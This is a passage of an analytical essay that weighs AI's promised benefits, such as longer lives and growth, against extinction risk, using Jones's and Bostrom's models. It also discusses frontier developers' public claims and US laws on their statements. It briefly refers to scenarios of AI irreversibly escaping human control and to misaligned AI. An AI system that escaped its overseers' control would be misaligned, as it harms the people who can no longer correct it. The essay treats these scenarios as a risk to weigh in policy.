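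Let u(c) be the wellbeing, or utility, of a year of life at consumption c, with death counting as zero. People want to make their expected utility, e^(−δT) × u(c), as large as possible. Running the AI a little longer costs them a chance δ of losing u(c). It also raises their consumption by g × c, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. They should continue until the cost equals the gain:

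δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c), which rearranges to u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side of the rearranged equation is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Judging by the figures officials use for safety policy, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio is about 6. If g is 10 per cent and δ is 1 per cent, the right side is 10. People should therefore use the AI until they are rich enough that a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

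How much richer people must become depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as they get richer. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If c is consumption relative to today's level, the value of a year of life is 6 + log c. It reaches 10 when log c is 4, which means consumption has grown about 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10 per cent annual growth. With an annual risk of 1 per cent, the chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

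Economists more often assume that extra consumption loses its value faster than it does under log utility. With a risk aversion of 2, doubling people's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, rather than to half. The value of a year of life is then 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 1.57. People should therefore stop after four and a half years, with a 57 per cent gain in consumption and a risk of about 4 per cent.

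If δ is 2 per cent, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should not start, even with log utility. Jones made up both values of δ for illustration, and nobody knows the true value. Under log utility, doubling δ from 1 to 2 per cent changes the best choice from accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction to taking no risk.

The growth rate matters just as much. With δ at 1 per cent, AI would have to push growth above 6 per cent a year to be worth any risk. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes a later essay in which Jones expects AI to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, because tasks that still need people slow down the rest. Jones's summary of that work, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), adds that these weak links may bring the dangers sooner, since an attacker has to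 break only one of them.

The simple model also has no growth without AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year. With utility close to logarithmic, the best period of AI use fell from 37 years to 15, which lowers the accepted risk from about 31 per cent to 14.

### Why longer life counts for more than income

With a risk aversion of 2, the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and would stay below 7 however rich people became, so even unlimited wealth would raise it by only a sixth. If the economy would otherwise stand still, that gain would justify a risk of at most one in seven. If it would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year, the limit falls to about 7 per cent.

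That 7 per cent comes from Jones's second model, in which society decides once whether to adopt an AI that either kills everyone immediately or works. Without AI, 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| What AI delivers if it works | Risk aversion 1.01 (close to log) | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
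| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

Longer life can justify more risk than extra income can. Each further rise in income adds less wellbeing, while an added year at the same standard of living is worth about as much as a year that extinction would take away. From one person's point of view, it makes no difference whether cancer or an AI causes their death, so a large enough fall in the risk of cancer can offset a new risk from AI.

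The same formula gives the risk that each promised benefit would justify on its own. With a risk aversion of 2, halving the death rate without any extra growth would justify a risk of about 26 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for growth alone. Cutting the death rate by a tenth, which adds 11 years to life expectancy, would justify about 5 per cent. A cure for a single disease would justify much less, because the people it saves later die of something else. If a cancer cure added three years to the average life, it would justify a risk of about 1.5 per cent.

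The argument for accepting such a risk therefore depends on the promise of a much longer life. A person with a risk aversion of 2 who would accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction for prosperity alone is tolerating more risk than their own preferences justify. If the same person firmly expected AI to double the human lifespan, they would need a reason outside this model to refuse that risk.

### Bostrom's calculation

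Bostrom also bases his estimates on longer life, but arrives at much higher figures for acceptable risk. He compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to surgery, and rejects the comparison of AI development to Russian roulette. Someone who declines to play roulette is safe, but people who decline to build superintelligence will still die of disease and old age, as 170,000 people do every day.

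His first calculation counts only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 per cent a year. Remaining life expectancy would then be about 1 ÷ 0.0007, or 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence would therefore raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone is below about 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

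At a risk of exactly 97 per cent, people would have 42 years left on average, but only because a 3 per cent chance of living another 1,400 years makes up for a 97 per cent chance of immediate death. The threshold also depends on how many years of life AI adds. If AI added 20 years instead of 1,360, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

When readers objected to the 97 per cent figure, Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and was not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. The model ignores how the benefits are shared and whether people value their thousandth year as much as their next one. The paper itself says its analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

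### Choosing when to launch

In later models, Bostrom lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Waiting has a price, because about 2.5 per cent of people die each year in the meantime. Write p₀ for the risk of launching today, r for the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ for the death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The wait that gives people the longest life expectancy is

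t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

A negative answer means launching at once. The table applies this formula to a starting risk of 50 per cent.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

In the 10 per cent row, people launch when the risk is still 19 per cent. Another year of work would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 2 per cent of people would die that year who would have survived an earlier launch. Waiting is pointless when progress in reducing the risk is very slow, and it need not be long when progress is very fast.

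Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. Caring less about the distant future favours a later launch, because the danger is immediate while most of the promised years are far away. Valuing each extra year less than the one before also favours a later launch, while a better quality of life after the launch favours an earlier one. These changes move the best launch date, but they rarely produce waits of many decades.

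The pace of safety work matters more. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study a finished artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of what human minds can do. He assumes very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown. The best time to pause is therefore after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it fully, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios the pause lasts months or a few years, and in some, reaching AGI sooner is better.

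Another version adds safety tests, in which people launch the system early if it keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing. The tests are useful only if the people in charge would hold back a system that failed.

The advice to go fast first is risky for the same reason. If a developer hurries to AGI and then can't pause because a rival is close behind, it has given up earlier safety work without getting the rapid safety progress that the pause was supposed to allow. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading companies are only a few months apart.

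### Future people and children

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects in *Full speed ahead!* to the exclusive focus on people alive today. He finds it especially odd coming from Bostrom, whose earlier work stressed how many people could live in the future.

In Bostrom's first model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is exactly as good as a plan that certainly kills 97 per cent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. Most people would find that plan monstrous, yet it is the better option for anyone who cares about humanity's future, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. Bostrom has replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, even if the expected deaths are equal. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why we should give no weight to the loss of all later generations.

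Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show that extinction differs from ordinary death for people who care about their descendants. A purely selfish person treats the two alike, so a 1 per cent yearly chance of dying and a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of human extinction add up to a total yearly risk of about 1.1 per cent. Someone who cares about a family line can count on births to make up for individual deaths, but no number of births protects the line against extinction. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction like the death of 10 per cent of the population, and says that rejecting this equivalence could lower the limits on acceptable risk.

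Even modest concern for later generations changes Bostrom's results. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year. If people alive now gave up a tenth of their life expectancy to make the launch safer, they would wait about 22 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch would fall from 32 per cent to 16. If future people counted as much as people alive now, the wait could be far longer, because a century's delay is a small loss to them compared with never existing.

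Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on what AI offers. When Jones reduced the discount on future wellbeing, the highest acceptable risk fell from 7.1 per cent to 3.1 per cent if AI brought only unlimited consumption (with a risk aversion of 2). But if AI also halved the death rate, the limit rose from 30 per cent to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. This result depends on the choice being now or never. If a later generation could build the same AI more safely, its descendants would get the longer lives anyway, and those longer lives would no longer justify a 91 per cent risk today.

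Others reject giving extinction special weight. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* defends judging AI with the standard policy tools that governments use for housing or medicine. On that view, the deaths that delaying AI would cause among people alive today count heavily against a delay.

Parents can care about what happens after they die without holding a theory about distant generations. Bostrom grants that an old person might prefer a later AI launch for a grandchild's sake, but argues that young people also love their parents and grandparents, who need the cures AI might bring soon, so the two concerns roughly cancel out. This conclusion is hasty, because two people can love each other unequally. Many grandparents would give up their own chance of a cure to protect a grandchild, and few would want the grandchild to make the same sacrifice for them.

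How much this matters depends on how many years AI promises. Suppose a grandmother has 12 years left and her grandson has 75. If AI offered them both 1,400 years, their limits would be 99 and 95 per cent, so adopting his point of view would hardly change her answer. If it offered each of them 20 extra years, her limit would be 63 per cent and his would be 21, so putting him first would cut the risk she would accept to a third.

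### Who benefits and who agrees

People can also differ widely from the average. In Jones's simple model with a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American, and 13 to someone who consumes twice as much. With growth of 10 per cent, the poorer person would want to start using AI even at a 2 per cent yearly risk of extinction, while the richer person would refuse at 1 per cent.

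Bostrom likewise finds that giving extra weight to people who are old, sick or poor shortens the optimal delay. This is a serious argument against comfortable people who are content to delay, but it assumes that the benefits would reach those who need them. If only one person in ten received the treatment and everyone else kept their 40 years, average life expectancy would still rise at any risk below 77 per cent, even though any risk would lower the life expectancy of the other nine.

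Consent is a separate issue from the odds because it concerns who may take the gamble. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, saving five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike AI companies, the driver asks the passengers first. If AI companies needed the agreement of every person on Earth, a single refusal could stop them, and the same rule would have blocked most large technologies. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, and in the later reply to Bostrom suggests a solid majority of the world's population.

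On this view, a gain on average isn't enough to justify acting. The calculated limit stays the same, but a developer would also need permission to impose even a 1 per cent risk. Someone dying of a disease that AI could cure might reply that nobody asked for their consent to a delay. That is a good reason to give sick people a full say in the decision, but it doesn't give a company the right to decide for everyone.

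A majority would also have to agree to a total risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development. As Häggström points out, companies could not apply that figure again to each new model. After 35 releases with a 2 per cent risk each, the overall chance of extinction would exceed 50 per cent.

### Whether the cures need superintelligence

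All the high limits depend on superintelligence being the only way to make lives much longer. If safer medical research would halve the death rate anyway, reckless development would add only faster growth. In Jones's second model, with a risk aversion of 2, the highest risk worth taking would then fall from 29 per cent to about 4 per cent.

Bostrom accepts that effective treatments for ageing, whether from specialised AI or ordinary research, could justify a much longer wait for safer AI. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, they might sensibly wait 50 years. But he treats this as a variation on the main case and never estimates how likely such treatments are, although his conclusions depend heavily on that likelihood.

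He also doubts that AI systems short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, since new medicines need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. A superintelligence might shorten both steps but probably wouldn't eliminate either. In his models, the death rate nevertheless falls immediately at launch, which makes an early launch look better than it would be.

### The option of waiting

A risk below the limit may still not be worth taking yet. A patient might reasonably accept a 4 per cent chance of dying in surgery, but not if a safer operation will be available next month. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until nobody can reduce the risk further, and only then apply limits like those in his models.

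Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates what a delay might achieve. In his scenario, a company that develops AI at full speed for 18 months has a 75 per cent chance of irreversibly losing control of it. The company could instead use all its computing power for safety research first, then follow the original development path. Because its computing power quadruples every year, starting a year late would let it follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving more for safety research.

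In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received from AI over five years, and everything they would have received in the first two. That is a small loss in exchange for avoiding most of the danger. But the starting risk and the productivity of safety research both come from forecasters' judgements, and Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive such research is. If the research achieves little, the same protection could take years longer.

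A short pause may not be worth it if it reduces the risk only slightly. Houlden modelled a six-month pause that lowered the yearly risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. In most cases the pause left people worse off, because it postponed growth of 30 per cent a year for little extra safety.

Waiting is also harder for one company than for everyone together. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in a large enough market, companies race to build AGI even when they expect that achieving it will leave them worse off. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as work moving to less careful countries or a temporary ban becoming permanent. *Against racing to AGI* argues that international cooperation could deliver most of the benefits that countries hope to gain from racing, at much smaller risk. If that is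 right, racing should be compared with cooperating, and the benefits that both would deliver can't justify the extra danger of racing.

Even people who think the present risk is worth taking have good reason to pay to reduce it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US GDP per person. Jones allows for the possibility that much of the money would achieve little, and still finds that most of his scenarios justify spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce the risk, even if future generations are given no weight.

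## What frontier developers say, and what the law requires of it

Weighing AI's benefits against its dangers, as Jones and Bostrom do in their models, requires some idea of how large each is. The heads of frontier developers describe the benefits at length and often give dates for them, but they seldom give a probability of catastrophe.

Amodei has written four long essays on the subject. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he imagines "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to run as millions of copies. He guesses it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, eliminating most cancer, curing most mental illness and doubling the human lifespan to about 150. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) discusses the dangers, and the two parts of *We Must Pace the Frontier* argue for slowing down.

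Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was close to building superintelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to end all disease, perhaps within a decade. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published a letter in July 2025 promising everyone a "personal superintelligence". Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has said that AI and robots will bring a "universal high income". In February 2025 he also put the chance of annihilation at 20 per cent.

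| Who and when | Benefit promised | Date and conditions | Chance of catastrophe | Who gains | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | Most cancer gone, lifespan doubled | 5–10 years after powerful AI, if all goes right | Not given | Everyone, poor countries more slowly | Not given |
| Amodei, January 2026 | A "hugely better world" | After powerful AI, if people act carefully | Not given; "odds are good" | Humanity | Others would build it anyway |
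| Amodei, September 2026 | Most major diseases cured, faster growth | 5–10 years, if people use AI carefully | Not given | Humanity | If nobody builds it, lost benefits or AI in autocrats' hands |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Advances in medicine, science and poverty reduction | No date; depends on careful building | Not given; "very small" with the right choices | The world | A pause might let autocracies build it first |
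| Altman, 2025 | Discoveries that are hard to imagine today | By 2035, if alignment is solved | Not given | Everyone, if access is wide | Not given |
| Hassabis, 2025 | An end to disease | Perhaps within a decade | Not given; "non-zero" in a later interview | Everyone | Not given |
| Zuckerberg, 2025 | A personal superintelligence | No firm date; needs care over safety | Not given | Individual users | Not given |
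| Musk, 2024–25 | A high income for all | No firm date | 20% | Everyone | Not given |

Musk is the only one in the table who puts a number on the risk. In Jones's model, with a risk aversion of 2, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only about 7 per cent. On those assumptions, the risk Musk estimates is too high to accept unless AI also lengthens lives considerably.

Amodei has given a number too, but not in these essays. At an Axios event in September 2025, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. That phrase could cover outcomes short of extinction. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls misaligned AI a real risk with a "measurable probability" but gives no figure. He avoids a single figure because the risk depends on how companies and governments behave. That is true, but he could still give a separate estimate for each way they might behave,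 as a doctor can estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack if they keep smoking and if they stop.

Amodei gave the same dates for cures in 2024 and 2026, but the later version doesn't state that they depend on when powerful AI arrives. In 2024, he made that condition explicit and thought that, on an aggressive timetable, his list of cures might be complete in 7 to 12 years, between 2031 and 2036. In September 2026, he put the cures 5 to 10 years away, which gives the same dates. The later version is a single sentence, and a reader could easily miss that it still depends on a kind of AI that may arrive late. The 2024 essay also discusses at length what slows medicine down, including experiments on living things and clinical trials.

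Some forecasts have already come true. Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that could produce new insights, and *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. This is good evidence that developers weren't exaggerating what AI could work out. It is weaker evidence about cures, which, unlike proofs, have to be tested on patients for several years.

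TechRadar also quotes Altman's claim that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp", which echoes what Strauss said about electricity in 1954. Altman says the good outcome depends on solving the alignment problem, meaning that developers can guarantee AI systems will act on what people really want in the long term. He says companies should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman's essay doesn't explain how anyone would solve the alignment problem. A reader could think of it as one item on a to-do list.

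The case against delaying AI is mostly about rivals. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. The first reason is a fear rather than a promised benefit. It resembles the case British ministers made for nuclear power, in which people accept one danger because another seems worse. Someone persuaded by it might support AI development without expecting AI to cure any diseases.

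In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei feels obliged to open with AI's great potential, and that he asserts without argument that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland (2026), who works at a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, disputes that claim in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group thinks a slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

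### Advertisements, campaign money and what staff believe

Far more people saw OpenAI's advertisement during the February 2025 Super Bowl than read essays of this length. The advertisement placed ChatGPT in a line of inventions that began with fire and the wheel. Advertisements like this use benefit framing without mentioning risks, since a one-minute film about human progress has little room for a warning and the advertiser has no commercial reason to include one.

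The industry also spends on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It presents AI as a source of jobs and growth, but much election advertising mentions neither AI's benefits nor AI policy. When the fund opposed Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, its advertisements attacked his past work for the software company Palantir. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

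The available evidence suggests that developers' employees believe their companies' promises, though the developers themselves may not. In October 2026 Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, which compares surveys of its staff and of American adults conducted that August. Of the staff who responded, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

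The staff may be right, given what AI has since done in mathematics. But they chose to work at an AI company, and many of them probably own part of it, so they also have reasons to be hopeful that are unrelated to the evidence. Most Americans don't expect even the scientific discovery that would have to come before a cure, which helps to explain why promises of cures seem to have had little effect on public fear. More also has to happen before a capability becomes a benefit, and an employee could expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and still expect AI to go badly wrong by 2035.

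### The charge that warnings are advertisements

Developers' warnings may also help sell their products. A company that says its technology could overpower humanity is also saying that the technology is extraordinarily capable, and investors may pay more attention to the capability than to the danger. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and so helps spread them. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (shaping regulation to suit itself).

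These are separate accusations, and the evidence for them differs. If warnings work as advertising to the general public, people who read about a danger should come to think the product more useful. In the experiments on nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, they came to think it less useful. AI might be an exception, because its danger comes from the same abilities as its usefulness. Investors and corporate customers may also react differently from the public. Still, the experiments suggest that telling ordinary people a chatbot might kill them is a poor way to make them value it.

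Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that every proposal in Amodei's September essay benefits Anthropic, which wants the government to make its competitors adopt tests and audits that it already carries out. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, writing that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion.

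Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators, the outside inspectors whom Amodei wants to give roughly the same access as employees. Karpf expects them to depend on the industry if Anthropic's backers pay them well, and to eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if they are paid poorly. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to check the energy company Enron. Bank supervisors also work inside the banks they supervise, but a government sends them and can impose fines.

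In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the idea that Amodei warns people to protect his market position, and sees him as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what is coming. This is an impression of Amodei's character, and other readers form a different one from the same essays. A rule can also be good for both Anthropic and everyone else. People can examine whether a proposal would reduce the risk without settling what Amodei privately wants.

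### Testing the reply with a six-week delay

An insincere company can issue a warning as easily as a sincere one. An act that costs the company money is better evidence of sincerity, provided the company doesn't get the money back in some other way. Amodei claims that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time. No accident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies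 are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project put the six-week delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland reports that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or around 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks, although the group suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so most of the progress still happens.

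We can learn little from this estimate about whether the delay makes the next model safer. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. If that work succeeds, a model that arrives two days late could be much less dangerous than one that arrived on time. But the estimate does weaken the claim that the delay was a large sacrifice, because competitors have less time to overtake a company whose research barely slows down.

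Investors don't seem to have seen much of a sacrifice either. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, to $98.85. One morning's trading is poor evidence, and investors were also reacting to the rest of the essay. They might reasonably value a company more highly for taking care, but an act that raises a company's value can't prove that it puts safety ahead of profit. The announcement also brought publicity, including ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Outsiders also can't easily tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November.

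At the same time, Anthropic decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones. Lifland predicts that continuing this practice throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group thinks would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

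He is therefore asking the government to impose a wait four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has accepted for itself. One would expect this from a company that takes the danger seriously and also wants to stay ahead, though it may look hypocritical. A wait that only Anthropic observes gives its competitors an advantage, which a legal wait would avoid by holding everyone back.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving models' abilities to safety work. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause is a better test of sincerity than the training delay, because a company that withholds a finished model gives up sales. The November 2026 announcements refute the idea that Anthropic's warnings are only talk, but they don't show that it would accept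 a loss large enough to let a competitor take the lead.

Calls for everyone to slow down together are weaker evidence, because a company gives up nothing until the others agree. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, notes that Altman and Musk quickly backed Amodei's September proposal and that Hassabis did so more cautiously. Altman said that month that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). In October, he told employees that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind its competitors while it waited for an agreement, according to a report by The Information relayed by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu, 2026).

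OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which appeared on the same day as Amodei's second essay, combines the two positions. Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and also propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The benefits they list include scientific discovery, treatments for disease and defence against cyberattacks.

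### State laws on statements about catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead people about whether they follow it. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

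Suppose a company announces that its new model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, when its own tests have shown that it can. SB 53 forbids this kind of statement if the help is serious enough to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. If the same company announces that the model will cure most cancers by 2030, and its scientists think this is nonsense, the law doesn't apply, because a cure isn't a catastrophic risk. Nor does it apply to an essay about cures that never mentions danger, unless the omission makes something else in the essay misleading.

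The statute's wording covers exaggerating a danger as well as playing it down. A developer could therefore also break the law by knowingly overstating the risk from its own model to impress investors, which is the worst version of the accusation that risk warnings are advertising. A prosecutor would struggle to prove this, because experts disagree so widely about loss of control that both very high and very low estimates can be reasonable and sincere.

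The ban also covers only the developer's own frontier models, which excludes any model trained with less computing power than the law's threshold, however capable it is. Amodei's claim that people can make the risks of AI "very small" with the right choices is a forecast about a whole industry, and a court would probably see it as an opinion held in good faith.

Only California's attorney general can sue, and only developers with revenue above $500 million face a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest of these companies, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Damage to the company's reputation might matter more than the fine.

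SB 53 addresses omitted risks differently, by requiring large developers to publish a summary of their assessment of the catastrophic risks when they release a new frontier model. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. A determined reader can therefore find out what the company thinks the dangers are, but someone who sees an advertisement about cures has no particular reason to look for the summary.

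New York's RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, will add similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general will be able to sue them for false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act covers safety but not inflated claims about benefits.

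Quartz reports that in January 2026 Amodei cited both laws as early templates. By June, he had concluded in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such transparency laws were not enough.

### Consumer law and securities law

Exaggerated claims about benefits fall under older, more general laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on deceptive business practices. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Companies also need a reasonable basis for factual claims before they advertise them. In 2024 the FTC acted against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000.

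The ban works well for claims about a product people can buy. If a developer sold a medical chatbot by claiming it diagnosed cancer better than doctors, the FTC could ask for the evidence. The ban is much harder to apply to a prediction that AI will cure most diseases in ten years, because the prediction is an opinion about the future and nobody is buying the cure. An essay by a chief executive may not count as advertising at all. Nike faced this issue after it publicly defended conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's highest court ruled in 2002 that such statements could be commercial speech, which gets less constitutional protection than political speech. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question.

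Consumer law is also poorly suited to challenging a company's failure to disclose catastrophic risk. The FTC asks whether the missing information would affect a consumer's choice, as a hidden fee would. An AI catastrophe would threaten people whether or not they subscribed to the chatbot, so a customer who learned of the danger might keep the subscription and vote for stricter laws. A false claim about safeguards is easier to challenge, because customers rely on safeguards when they choose a product. Consumer law does not cover campaign advertisements.

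In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had used these powers on two frontier developers. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and had sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Karpf cites former FTC chair Lina Khan's argument that the agency could be much more aggressive towards AI companies. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order.

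Of these bodies of law, only securities law clearly covers both inflated benefits and omitted risks. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future* that Anthropic filed its prospectus in the last week of October 2026 and that its shares were trading by late November. People who buy shares in such an offering can sue if the registration documents misstate something important to investors. They can also sue if the documents omit an important fact that the rules require or that is needed to keep the rest from being misleading. The company is liable even if the mistake was innocent.

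A danger can be important to investors even if it is unlikely. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its size. A 2 per cent chance of a disaster that wipes out a company worth $500 billion is an expected loss of $10 billion, which most investors would want to know about. But the law counts only what shareholders could lose. The same disaster might kill a million people who own no shares, and their deaths would count only if they led to lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation.

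After the offering, a broader rule against fraud covers anything a listed company tells the market, including an essay on its chief executive's website. This makes the training delay more believable, because by 30 November Amodei was writing as the head of a listed company, and investors could have sued if he had knowingly invented it. The rule also prohibits half-truths, such as praising a model's safety record while hiding a serious incident, but it doesn't prohibit silence by itself.

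Securities law also gives companies a reason to publish warnings. A listed company that publishes meaningful cautions alongside a forecast has some protection if the forecast turns out to be wrong, although this doesn't apply to a first sale of shares. Its lawyers will therefore want any promise of cures to appear with a list of what could go wrong, and an investor who reads the company's filings may get a fuller account of the danger than someone who sees its television advertisement. No American law requires a developer that promises cures to the general public to mention catastrophic risk in the same place, although television advertisements for medicines must mention major side effects.

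## How a frontier developer could communicate honestly

A developer could obey all of these laws and still leave the public badly mistaken about what it is building. Under a stricter test, communication is honest if readers end up with beliefs that match the evidence, whether or not they then accept the technology.

A company can fail this test without lying. The surgeon who talked about grandchildren and mentioned the risk of death only once said nothing false, but left the patient badly misinformed. A company can also pass the test but fail to persuade readers, who may understand the evidence and then ask their government to stop the project. Where experts disagree, readers whose beliefs match the evidence know roughly how widely.

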